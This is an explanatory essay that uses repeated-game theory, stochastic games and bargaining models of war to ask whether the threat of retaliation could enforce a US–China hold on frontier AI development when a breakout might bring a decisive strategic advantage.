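# Decisive strategic advantage and whether the threat of retaliation can enforce AI restraint

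## Holding AI at a fixed level and the temptation to break out

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over rivals so large that its holder can dominate all of them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly discuss it as a prize, because the first country or company to build AI far beyond human ability might win one. It also matters for how rivals could enforce an agreement not to build such AI yet. States that make such an agreement have no court to enforce it, so they have to rely on the threat of retaliation. But retaliation comes after the cheating, and by then a cheater with a decisive strategic advantage might be too powerful to punish.

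A hold is an agreement to keep the most capable AI at or below a set level for a time, or merely a shared practice of doing so. A party breaks out when it leaves a hold, openly or in secret, to race ahead.

### What a hold is for

Holding AI at a fixed level gives researchers more time for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as their makers and users intend. The AI has to stay below the level at which it could cause a catastrophe but still be capable enough to be worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. Amodei thinks the models of 2026 are different, and that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

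Capable models can also do some of the research themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured progress in closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while a group of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Even so, the experiment suggests that holding AI at roughly its 2026 level would leave researchers with useful assistants.

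*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that helps in thinking about how long a hold would have to last. The safety range is the highest level of capability that a developer can build or deploy safely, and safety research raises it. The capability frontier is the level the developer has actually reached. Development is safe while the frontier stays below the range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the range stands at 10 and rises by 1 a year, while the frontier stands at 9 and rises by 2 a year. They meet after one year, and each advance beyond that point is unsafe. If the developer instead stops at 9 for three years, the range rises to 13, and the developer can then resume the old pace for four years before the two meet.

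The example assumes that safety research continues at the same speed during the hold. Some people who favour racing doubt this, because they think progress in alignment depends on having ever more capable AI to work with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the pace of development, each generation of AI has half as long to contribute to safety work before its successor replaces it. Both points can be true, and together they are a reason to hold AI at a high level rather than a low one.

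Holding AI at a level high enough to be useful, though, leaves every party with the means to break out. AI that can do alignment research can probably also do much of the work of building better AI, since both consist largely of writing code and running experiments on models. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a form of "pacing" in which companies move computing power and staff away from the riskiest AI research and towards safety work and practical applications. A company that did this would still own its chips and models, and could return them to the forbidden work whenever it liked.

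### The players and the missing court

Few parties would have to agree to hold AI at a fixed level. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that only rich states with AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks). In practice they mean the United States with its allies, and perhaps China. The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, names DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance as their Chinese counterparts. Goldstein judges that the Chinese companies are behind, but that the American lead rests mainly on better access to computing power and may not last. On this view, a global pause would require China's agreement.

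A government could enforce restraint among companies in its own country by licensing, inspecting and fining them, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support. But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China, so even a domestic slowdown soon raises the question of what China will do.

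Nobody can enforce a hold on AI between the United States and China. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries have a veto. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, not general disorder. Anarchy gives rise to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the mere possibility of one state taking over the world through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma. A state that succeeded could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", with itself at the top. Rendall and colleagues also mention the hope that very advanced AI might one day let states make binding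 commitments to each other, but a hold has to work before such AI exists.

### How a small lead could become a large one

In most technologies, rivals can tolerate the other side having a small lead. AI may be different because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. IFP divides that work into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and "research taste" (deciding which experiments are worth running). Automation of the engineering is well under way. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. People still make most of the choices about research direction.

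If AI took over those choices too, each system could use its better research skills to build a still better system. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call the extreme case, in which capability rises sharply in a short time, an intelligence explosion.

Carl Shulman (2011) argued that a state that started an intelligence explosion first might be only a few months ahead of its rivals in time but many generations ahead in technology. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of AI takes six months to build and that China is six months, or one generation, behind the United States. The United States then automates its research and starts producing a generation every month. Six months later, China reaches the point where the United States started automating, and the gap has grown to six generations even though China has not slowed down. If China then automates its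 own research and matches the monthly pace, the gap stops growing but does not close.

The gap will close if each further generation is harder to reach than the one before, and there are other reasons to doubt that a very large gap will develop. IFP considers it possible that full automation would only continue the existing trend, or that a shortage of data would limit it. Anthropic adds that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part sets the pace, and that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company. But even a modest chance of a very large gap may be enough to threaten a hold, because each side has to consider what happens if the other gets there first.

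### Size, power and permanence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defining it as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The standard is relative. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes.

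People who say that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage often make three claims at once, one of which is that the leader's AI will be far better than anyone else's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a one-level lead would be enough. They suggest that an actor with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Shulman similarly thought that a lead of many generations was much more likely to let a state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals than any one generation was to be decisive against the one just before it.

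A separate claim is that the leader can convert its lead into power over rivals. In the usual account, AI that does most human work brings economic and technological superiority, which then brings military superiority. Any of these steps could fail. Katzke and Futerman point out that a leader facing another nuclear power would have to undermine its rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Mateusz, in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger by every measure but, in Mateusz's judgement, still failed. Evidently, a much more powerful country can't always make its opponent obey. Being able to destroy a rival isn't enough either, and is probably easier to achieve than being able to rule one.

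The remaining claim is that the advantage lasts, which Bostrom's definition leaves open. His term "singleton" does cover it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his definition of a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, "capable of preventing any threats to its own existence and supremacy". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) makes the advantage itself close to permanent by definition, because it requires effective countermeasures to every possible move by opponents. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) observes that even a sufficient gap may have to last for a while before it has any effect. In the example of the six generations, the United States might have only months to act before China catches up.

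Permanent dominance is the outcome in which the holder of a decisive strategic advantage uses it so successfully that no rival can ever challenge or punish them. This outcome matters for enforcing a hold because a cheater escapes retaliation for good only if their lead is large, usable and lasting. A cheater with a large lead but no way to coerce rivals still faces their sanctions and weapons, and one who can coerce them for only two years faces the same threats once the two years are over.

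### One round of the game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game-theory model of a bargain that each side would rather break. In this version, the United States and China each choose whether to hold or race for one period of perhaps a year. Neither sees the other's choice until the period is over. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | China holds | China races |
|---|---|---|
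| **United States holds** | 3 each | US 0, China 5 |
| **United States races** | US 5, China 0 | 1 each |

If both sides hold, each gets what is conventionally called the reward, R = 3. If one side races while the other holds, the racer gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the other side gets 0. If both race and nobody wins, each gets the punishment payoff, P = 1. T represents a head start of one period, which the rival can still respond to later; permanent dominance would be worth more.

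If China holds, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same reasoning applies to China. Both race and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by holding. As Katzke and Futerman note, this is the only Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, meaning the only pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

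Promising beforehand does not help, because it does not change the payoffs in the table. Players have two motives for racing, the fear of ending up with 0 and the wish to get 5 instead of 3. Inspection can at best remove the fear, because a player who knows for certain that the rival is holding still does better by racing. Anthropic describes the incentive to defect quietly as enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". To remove the temptation, something has to lower the payoff for racing while the rival holds from 5 to below 3.

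In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use 4, 3, 2 and 0 to set out the case for racing, and they get the same result because the order is the same. They then reject that order, as do Katzke and Futerman, because winning the race may be no better than mutual restraint, or may be much worse. If they are right, a hold is much easier to keep than in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side would gain by cheating.

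The problem is now practical. On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development. But in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) found no similar shift in China, and Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead allowed.

But the United States and China will face the same choice again next year and the year after, so a player who stands to lose many future payoffs of 3 by taking a 5 today has a reason to hold. That reason depends on later rounds in which the other side can retaliate. Since a breakout in any round might make that round the last, it is unclear whether the prospect of later rounds can keep both sides holding.

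## How the threat of future punishment enforces agreements

In a repeated game, the same players face the same table of payoffs in every round and can see what happened in earlier rounds. Folk theorems are the main results about when the threat of later retaliation can sustain cooperation. They got their name because the basic idea circulated among game theorists before anyone published it.

### The grim trigger

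The simplest such threat is the grim trigger, in which a player holds until anyone races, then races forever. If the United States and China both follow it, whether the United States would gain by breaking out depends on how much it cares about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ today if it comes next round, 3δ² if it comes the round after, and so on.

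If nobody breaks out, the United States gets R every period. Call the value of that whole stream V. It consists of R today plus the same stream starting one period later, so V = R + δV, which gives V = R/(1−δ). If the United States races today instead, it gets T once. From the next period on both sides race, and it gets P each time, which is worth δP/(1−δ) today. So it has no reason to race if

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

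Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, holding forever is worth 30 and racing is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so the threat works. At δ = 0.4, holding is worth 5 and racing about 5.7, so the threat fails. A harsher threat would not help, because a player who always races gets at least 1 per period whatever its rival does, and the grim trigger already reduces a cheater's payoff to 1 per period.

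δ is not only a matter of patience. It also covers the chance that there will be no next round. If a government values next year at 0.95 of this year, and sees a 20% chance that the contest will be over by then, its δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

### What the theorems prove

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, generalised this reasoning beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any arrangement that leaves each of them better off than a Nash equilibrium of the single round would. More exactly, suppose the one-round game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs y₁, …, yₙ, and the players can reach payoffs v₁, …, vₙ with vᵢ greater than yᵢ for every player. Then, for every δ close enough to 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium where each player i averages vᵢ per period. The proof uses the same threat as above, that after any deviation everyone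 plays the one-round equilibrium forever.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, replaced the one-round equilibrium with a benchmark that can be lower, the minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible to what they do. For two players, they proved that any feasible pair of payoffs above both players' minimax levels can be achieved as average payoffs in an equilibrium of the repeated game when δ is close enough to 1. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning roughly that players would carry out the punishments they threaten. In the running example, the minimax payoff is 1, the same as the payoff when both race, so the new benchmark makes no difference. It matters in games where players can hurt each other more than they do in the one-round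 equilibrium.

These results show that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Both sides racing forever is also an equilibrium at every δ. If the players are patient enough, a lopsided deal is also an equilibrium. For example, the United States could openly race every fourth year while China holds, for an average payoff of about 3.5 for the United States and 2.25 for China. Each would get only 1 under the punishment, so both would rather accept the deal than trigger it. Because the theorem allows so many equilibria, the rivals must still work out which one they are following.

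### Whether the victim would carry out the threat

A threat deters only if the rival expects the victim to carry it out. Game theorists formalize this idea as subgame perfection. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if, after every possible history of play, each player's remaining plan is still a best response to the others' plans. This includes histories that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies.

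The grim trigger passes this test. Once China has raced, the United States expects it to race in every later round. Racing is the best response to a racing rival, so the United States loses nothing by carrying out the threat. A threat to start a war if an agreement is broken might well fail, because by then fighting could leave the victim worse off than giving in.

The classical folk theorem let players threaten to hold a cheater to the minimax payoff forever, even if carrying out the threat would be ruinous for them. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed how to make threats credible when players do not discount the future. The players punish a cheater just long enough to cancel the gain, then punish anyone who refuses to punish, then anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which this fails once players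 discount. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the cheater, each layer of punishment has to be harsher than the last, but discounting limits how harsh a punishment can be because distant rounds count for little.

The proposed punishment for two players is simpler. After a deviation, each side holds the other to its minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original agreement. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it, so both sides have a reason to complete it.

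A temporary punishment, in which both sides race for a while, also works in the running example. Two rounds of racing reduce the cheater's payoff by 2δ + 2δ², compared with a gain of 2 from cheating, so they deter any player with δ of at least about 0.62. A single round is never enough for a player who discounts at all. Real governments might prefer a temporary punishment to the grim trigger, even though it requires more patience, because one mistake would not end the hold permanently.

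With three or more players, severe punishments may not be credible if the players' interests are too similar. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Any two could hold the third to zero, but only by getting zero themselves, and no credible threat can push the average payoff below a quarter. Their theorem for three or more players therefore assumes that the players' interests differ enough for the group to reward those who punish without also rewarding the cheater.

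Even a subgame perfect threat may be hard to believe if the players can talk. After a breakout, both sides would do better by agreeing to go back to 3 each than by racing for 1 each. If they expect to make that deal, they have no reason to fear the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found that in many games this prospect strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain.

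One way around this is a punishment that benefits the victim. Suppose the cheater has to hold for one round while the victim races, after which both hold again. The victim gets 5 in that round, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. With the payoffs in the running example, this deters cheating if δ is at least 2/3. But the cheater has to accept the punishment, and it will do so only if it still needs the other side's cooperation afterwards.

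### Whether anyone notices

If nobody ever discovers a breakout, the cheater can collect 5 in every round, and no threat will deter it. Late discovery also weakens the threat. If the rival needs two rounds to find out, the cheater collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Evidence of cheating often arrives on time but is ambiguous. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members have agreed to limit production. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so it can't tell whether a low price means that someone cheated or that demand was weak. The firms agree that whenever the price falls below a trigger price, they will all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm that produces slightly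 more than its quota earns more now but makes a return to competition more likely. The firms set their quotas so that the expected loss from that competition offsets the immediate gain.

In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that nobody caused the low price, but they cannot agree to overlook it, because a firm that expected them to do so would start to cheat. Similarly, under a hold on AI, rivals who watch each other through ambiguous evidence would sometimes have to retaliate for a breakout that never happened.

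*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general method for finding which payoffs players can sustain when they see only noisy signals of each other's actions. The method splits each equilibrium payoff into what a player gets today and what it can expect from tomorrow on, which must itself be an equilibrium payoff. This property, called self-generation, reduces an endless game to a series of one-period problems. The paper also shows that players need only consider extreme responses to each signal, which makes the equilibria much simpler to describe.

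Patience can make up for poor evidence, but only to a point. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals players see. Payoff variance measures how much the deviating player's payoff varies over the course of play. This variation matters because a signal creates an incentive only if it leads to something good or bad for the player. If detectability is very low relative to 1−δ, players can do little better than in a single round.

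They apply this bound to a prisoner's dilemma with a grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, in which each player's action produces a signal that is correct with some fixed probability. Players with δ = 0.9 could easily cooperate if they could see each other's actions. The bound still permits cooperation in more than 99% of rounds when the signals are right 90% of the time, but in fewer than 4% when they are right only 51% of the time.

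### Why a known last round is a problem

Suppose the United States and China agree to hold for ten rounds, and both know that the game ends after the tenth. In round ten, neither side can be punished later for racing, so both race. Both can foresee this in round nine. Since nothing they do in round nine will change what happens in round ten, they have no reason to hold in round nine either. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so both sides race from the start. The result would be the same with a hundred rounds or with more patient players.

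An uncertain end avoids this, because in every round there is some chance of another. A small doubt about the rival can also be enough. Suppose each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other stubbornly follows the grim trigger, whatever its interests. With the payoffs from the running example and no discounting, a method from Fudenberg and Maskin then implies an equilibrium in which both sides hold as long as at least 25 rounds remain. A side that broke out would reveal that it was not stubborn and lose the chance of a long run of 3s.

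The unravelling also depends on the single round of the prisoner's dilemma having only one equilibrium. Suppose each side has a third option, to cut all economic ties, and that both sides get −2 in any round in which either of them uses it. Both sides cutting ties is then a second equilibrium, because neither can restore trade alone. In a two-round game, the players can now agree to hold in the first round and race in the second, but to cut ties in the second if anyone races in the first. A player who races early gains 2 in the first round and loses 3δ in the second, so both sides hold in the first round if δ is at least 2/3. The threat is credible even in the last round, because cutting ties is a best response to a rival who is doing the same.

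Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved a folk theorem in *Finitely Repeated Games*. If each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the single round, and some weak further conditions hold, then a long enough finite game has subgame perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible payoffs above the minimax levels. Players use the last few rounds to reward or punish earlier play, and in a long game those rounds barely affect the average.

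Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, worked out exactly when this is possible. It can be enough for one player to have two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game. The others can use the difference to influence that player's behaviour near the end, which may create two different payoffs for a second player, and so on until every player can be punished. Players this process never reaches get their one-round equilibrium payoff in every finite game, however long it is. The process cannot start in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because its one-round game has only one equilibrium.

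Even an endless game does not always allow cooperation. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, consider a prisoner's dilemma that goes on forever but in which the discount factor δ falls over time towards 0.5. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If cheating on a cooperator pays 4, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.5. δ always stays above that, and players who are patient enough early on can cooperate. If cheating pays 5, the threshold is 0.6. δ eventually falls below it, and cooperation is impossible from then on. Players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in earlier rounds either, just as in a game with a known last round. Rivals who expect their relationship to become steadily more fragile could face the same problem even without a fixed end date.

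### When a defection changes the game

All these theorems assume that the players face the same options and payoffs in every round, whatever happened earlier, so the victim of a breakout can still punish it. If the United States races, China may lose that round, but it can race in the next one with the same effect as before.

Stochastic games, which Shapley introduced in 1953, drop this assumption. In each period the game is in some state, such as one firm being ahead of another. The state determines the payoffs, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the folk theorem to these games. The theorem requires, roughly, that when players are very patient, the starting state doesn't affect the average payoffs they could reach or how severely they can punish each other. *Stochastic games with hidden states* (Yamamoto, 2019)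 explains, in a related setting, that this kind of independence lets players reward and punish each other flexibly through future payoffs.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, describe a class of games that meet the requirement. In an irreducible game, no single player can prevent play from eventually moving from any state to any other. They mention a model in which a firm gains know-how by making sales and loses it through "organizational forgetting". Even a large lead today hardly affects a firm's position in the distant future, so its rivals can still punish it for cheating.

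The theorem is about the limit as δ approaches 1, though, and a temporary lead can matter a lot to less patient players. The next five periods make up about 5% of the total weight that a player with δ = 0.99 gives to the present and future, but 83% for a player with δ = 0.7. A lead of five periods may be nearly all the less patient player cares about.

An absorbing state is one that a game can never leave once it enters. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be seen as the first period of an endless game with two states, one of them absorbing. The players choose once, and the game then moves to the absorbing state, where nothing they do has any effect. The game formally lasts forever, but the players cannot use the later rounds to punish each other.

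In the following example, the players can choose whether to enter the absorbing state. Two firms, A and B, share a market. As in the running example, each earns 3 if both keep to an agreed price and 1 if both undercut it. If only one undercuts, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Firm A has larger reserves, and if A undercuts while B keeps to the agreed price, B goes bankrupt at the end of the period and never returns. From then on, A earns 4 per period as a monopolist and B earns nothing.

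| | Both firms in the market | Only A left |
|---|---|---|
| **Average payoffs the firms could reach** | Many, including 3 each | Only 4 for A and 0 for B |
| **Lowest payoff that B can force on A** | 1 | 4 |

Both rows depend on the state no matter how patient the firms are, so the game fails Dutta's requirement. Keeping to the agreed price is worth 3/(1−δ) to A, and undercutting is worth 5 + 4δ/(1−δ). Undercutting is better at every δ, and its advantage grows as A becomes more patient, because a patient firm puts more weight on the years of monopoly. B can predict this, so it has no reason to keep to the agreed price either.

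But an absorbing state doesn't always ruin cooperation. Suppose two countries share a fishery with the same payoffs as before, except that if either overfishes, the stock collapses at the end of the season and both get 0 forever. Overfishing now yields 5 once and nothing afterwards, so each country keeps to its quota if 3/(1−δ) is at least 5. This requires a δ of at least 0.4, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary grim trigger. Neither country has to carry out a punishment, because the collapse already reduces both countries' future payoffs to 0.

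These two cases differ in what the cheater gets per period in the state it can't leave. If it gets at least the 3 it would get from cooperating, no amount of patience will prevent cheating. If it gets less, a patient enough player will still cooperate. Permanent dominance, if a breakout could achieve it, would be an absorbing state, and people usually assume it would be more like A's monopoly than the ruined fishery.

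## The case that one successful breakout removes the punishment

In the example of the two firms, A knew that undercutting would bankrupt B. A government considering a breakout from a hold on AI development could not be so sure of the result. Its automated research might stall, or its rival might notice and catch up. But a breakout can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, because permanent dominance would benefit the winner in every later round.

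### Adding a permanent prize

Keep the payoffs of the running example and add one more, D = 10 per period for a country with permanent dominance. Suppose the United States breaks out while China holds. It gets 5 in that round, as before. Then, with probability p, it reaches permanent dominance and gets 10 in every later round. Otherwise China stops it in time, and both race from then on for 1 each. Let V now stand for what the United States can expect in each later round:

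V = pD + (1−p)P.

With these numbers, V is 1 + 9p. It takes the place of P in the grim-trigger calculation. Holding forever is worth R/(1−δ) and breaking out is worth T + δV/(1−δ), so the hold survives only if

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−V).

| Chance of permanent dominance (p) | Expected payoff per later round (V) | δ needed to keep holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 2.35 | 0.75 |
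| 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 2/9 (about 0.22) | 3 | No δ below 1 is enough |

The government with a δ of 0.76 in the earlier example would still hold at p = 0.15 but not at p = 0.2. V equals R when p = (R−P)/(D−P), which is 2/9 here. Above that point, the United States expects more from each round after a breakout than from each round of the hold, and it also gets the extra 2 at the start, so no degree of patience will make it hold.

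China's threat is as harsh as before, since a cheater who fails still gets only 1 per round. But China can carry it out only if the breakout fails, so making the threat harsher has a limited effect. Suppose China could threaten to cut all economic ties forever, which would leave both sides with −2 per round. The limit on p would rise from 2/9 to 5/12, or about 42%, and above that even this threat would not deter cheating.

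Forgiving punishments deter much less than the grim trigger does. In the ordinary game, two rounds of racing followed by a return to the hold were enough to deter a player with δ of at least 0.62. When permanent dominance is possible, the same punishment fails against a player with δ = 0.9 once p is a little over 2%, because the player risks only two bad rounds for a chance at a permanent gain. The grim trigger deters the same player until p is almost 20%. So rivals who would like a mild punishment, in case one of them retaliates by mistake, may not be able to rely on one.

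### Why patience stops helping

The total gain from breaking out is

(T−R) + δ(V−R)/(1−δ).

The first part is the immediate gain of 2, and the second part covers all later rounds. The second part is a loss if V is less than R and a gain if V is greater than R, and in both cases it gets bigger as δ rises. The ordinary folk theorem relies on the loss, because patient players cooperate when they care about the punishment. At p = 0.3, for instance, the second part is a gain, and the total gain from breaking out is 2.7 for a player with δ = 0.5, 8.3 at δ = 0.9 and 71.3 at δ = 0.99.

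At p = 0.3, an impatient government would break out too, to get the immediate gain of 5. But a government that plans for the next century has the most to gain from cheating, even though it would normally be the better treaty partner.

A hold may fail even while p is still low. Chips may keep improving during the hold and researchers may keep having ideas, so a breakout could become more likely to succeed each year. If both sides expect p to pass 2/9 in five years, they expect the hold to collapse then whatever they do, so it fails from the start, as it would if both sides knew which round was the last.

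### Fear of being the one who held

The United States might break out because it wants a decisive strategic advantage, as assumed so far, or because it fears that China will gain one first.

Suppose both governments are patient enough that neither would break out if it fully trusted the other to hold, but the United States thinks China might break out this year. If both break out this year, neither gets a head start, and each gets 1 per round from then on. If China breaks out while the United States holds, the United States gets nothing this year. After that, it either gets nothing ever again, with probability p, or gets 1 per round. If both hold this year, assume they keep holding.

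With δ = 0.9 and no chance of permanent dominance (p = 0), the United States should keep holding unless it thinks a Chinese breakout is more than 94% likely, because being cheated would mean only one bad round. This threshold falls to 81% at p = 0.1 and 18% at p = 0.19. These thresholds are calculated with life under a dominant China valued at 0 per round, the same as the one-round payoff for holding while the other side races. If it is valued at −10 instead, the threshold at p = 0.1 falls from 81% to 42%.

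China can make the same calculation. If it thinks American suspicion might be close to the limit, it has reason to expect an American breakout, and so reason to break out itself. A hold could collapse this way even though both governments wanted it to continue.

In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Even if AI could never let a country destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, a government might attack because it feared that its rival was about to gain that ability.

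Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect that China would sign limits on AI and then ignore them, while American law would hold American companies to the agreement. They conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China the chips and tools it needs. If a Chinese breakout were nearly certain, the calculations above would support them at almost any p. But part of their evidence is China's conduct under trade agreements, where cheating does not risk setting off a race that leaves China permanently worse off. They also believe that China is behind in both AI models and hardware, which should make a Chinese breakout less likely to succeed.

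### Why a promise to be generous is not credible

A country that expected to win could try to calm its rival by promising to treat it well afterwards. If China believed that an American victory would leave it safe and prosperous, it would have less reason to race. The theory of war helps explain why China might doubt such a promise.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, starts from the puzzle that war is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they might still fight is that they can't trust each other to keep to the settlement, which is known as a commitment problem. This can arise even if both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, so better communication won't necessarily solve it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, with no risk of retaliation,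 but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may not be able to keep the peace. If p is high, rivals in a hold are in much the same position, because the best outcome for each is a breakout that leaves the other unable to retaliate.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each period. Either can use force to secure an expected share of the whole stream, but fighting destroys part of it. State 1 is weak now and will soon be strong. To keep state 2 from attacking now, state 1 has to offer at least as much as state 2 could win by fighting. State 1 can hand over all of this period's benefit and promise a share of later ones, but state 2 won't believe a promise that leaves state 1 with less than it could by then take by force. If state 1 will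 soon be able to take 95% of the benefits, the most it can credibly promise state 2 from then on is 5%.

Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each state can secure by force from time t onwards, and let B be the value of the whole stream. Then state 2 prefers to fight if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much state 1's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared once each state has as much as it could get by force. So bargaining fails if power shifts by more than the surplus in one period.

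The condition is simpler if state 1's chance of winning a war will rise once, by Δ, and then stay the same. If war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, sufficiently patient states will fight if Δ(1−d) > d. The rise must be more than about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of what is at stake, and more than about 67 points if it destroys 40%. If war destroys half or more, no rise is large enough. Permanent dominance would be about as large a shift in power as there could be. But a war between nuclear powers might well destroy more than half of what they were fighting over, and in this model the weaker side would then have no reason to start one. Patience has the same effect here as it does above p = 2/9. The more a state cares about the future, the less it can accept a permanent loss of power in return for peace now.

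Powell shows that the same condition applies to first strikes. When attacking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which in effect shifts power towards the rival. Similarly, every year that the United States holds back, it gives China another chance to break out first.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes its rival a little stronger. If power changes smoothly, the weakening state never fights, even though waiting leaves it weaker. Its rival asks for slightly more each time, always leaving it just willing to accept. War comes only if some concession makes power jump suddenly. Rivals might similarly be able to keep adjusting the terms of a hold if one side's advantage in AI grew slowly, but an intelligence explosion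 might not give them time.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it, mainly because of commitment problems. Fearon himself is less worried. In the same volume as Mueller, he doubts that AI will free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

### How the argument developed

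Carl Shulman was one of the first to ask whether states could enforce limits on AI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) describes a dispute between people who wanted regulation to slow AI down, to allow time to make it safe, and people who thought competition between countries would defeat any such attempt. The second group sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examines how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

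Two years later, in an outline for another paper with Stuart Armstrong, Shulman listed enforcement as one difference between controlling AI and controlling nuclear weapons. States can punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but "a covert intelligence explosion could allow a treaty violator to withstand later sanctions". A new nuclear power does not overwhelm the existing ones, because they have their own weapons and can protect their allies. A country that emerged from an intelligence explosion well ahead might have capabilities that nobody could counter. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI would be harder to control.

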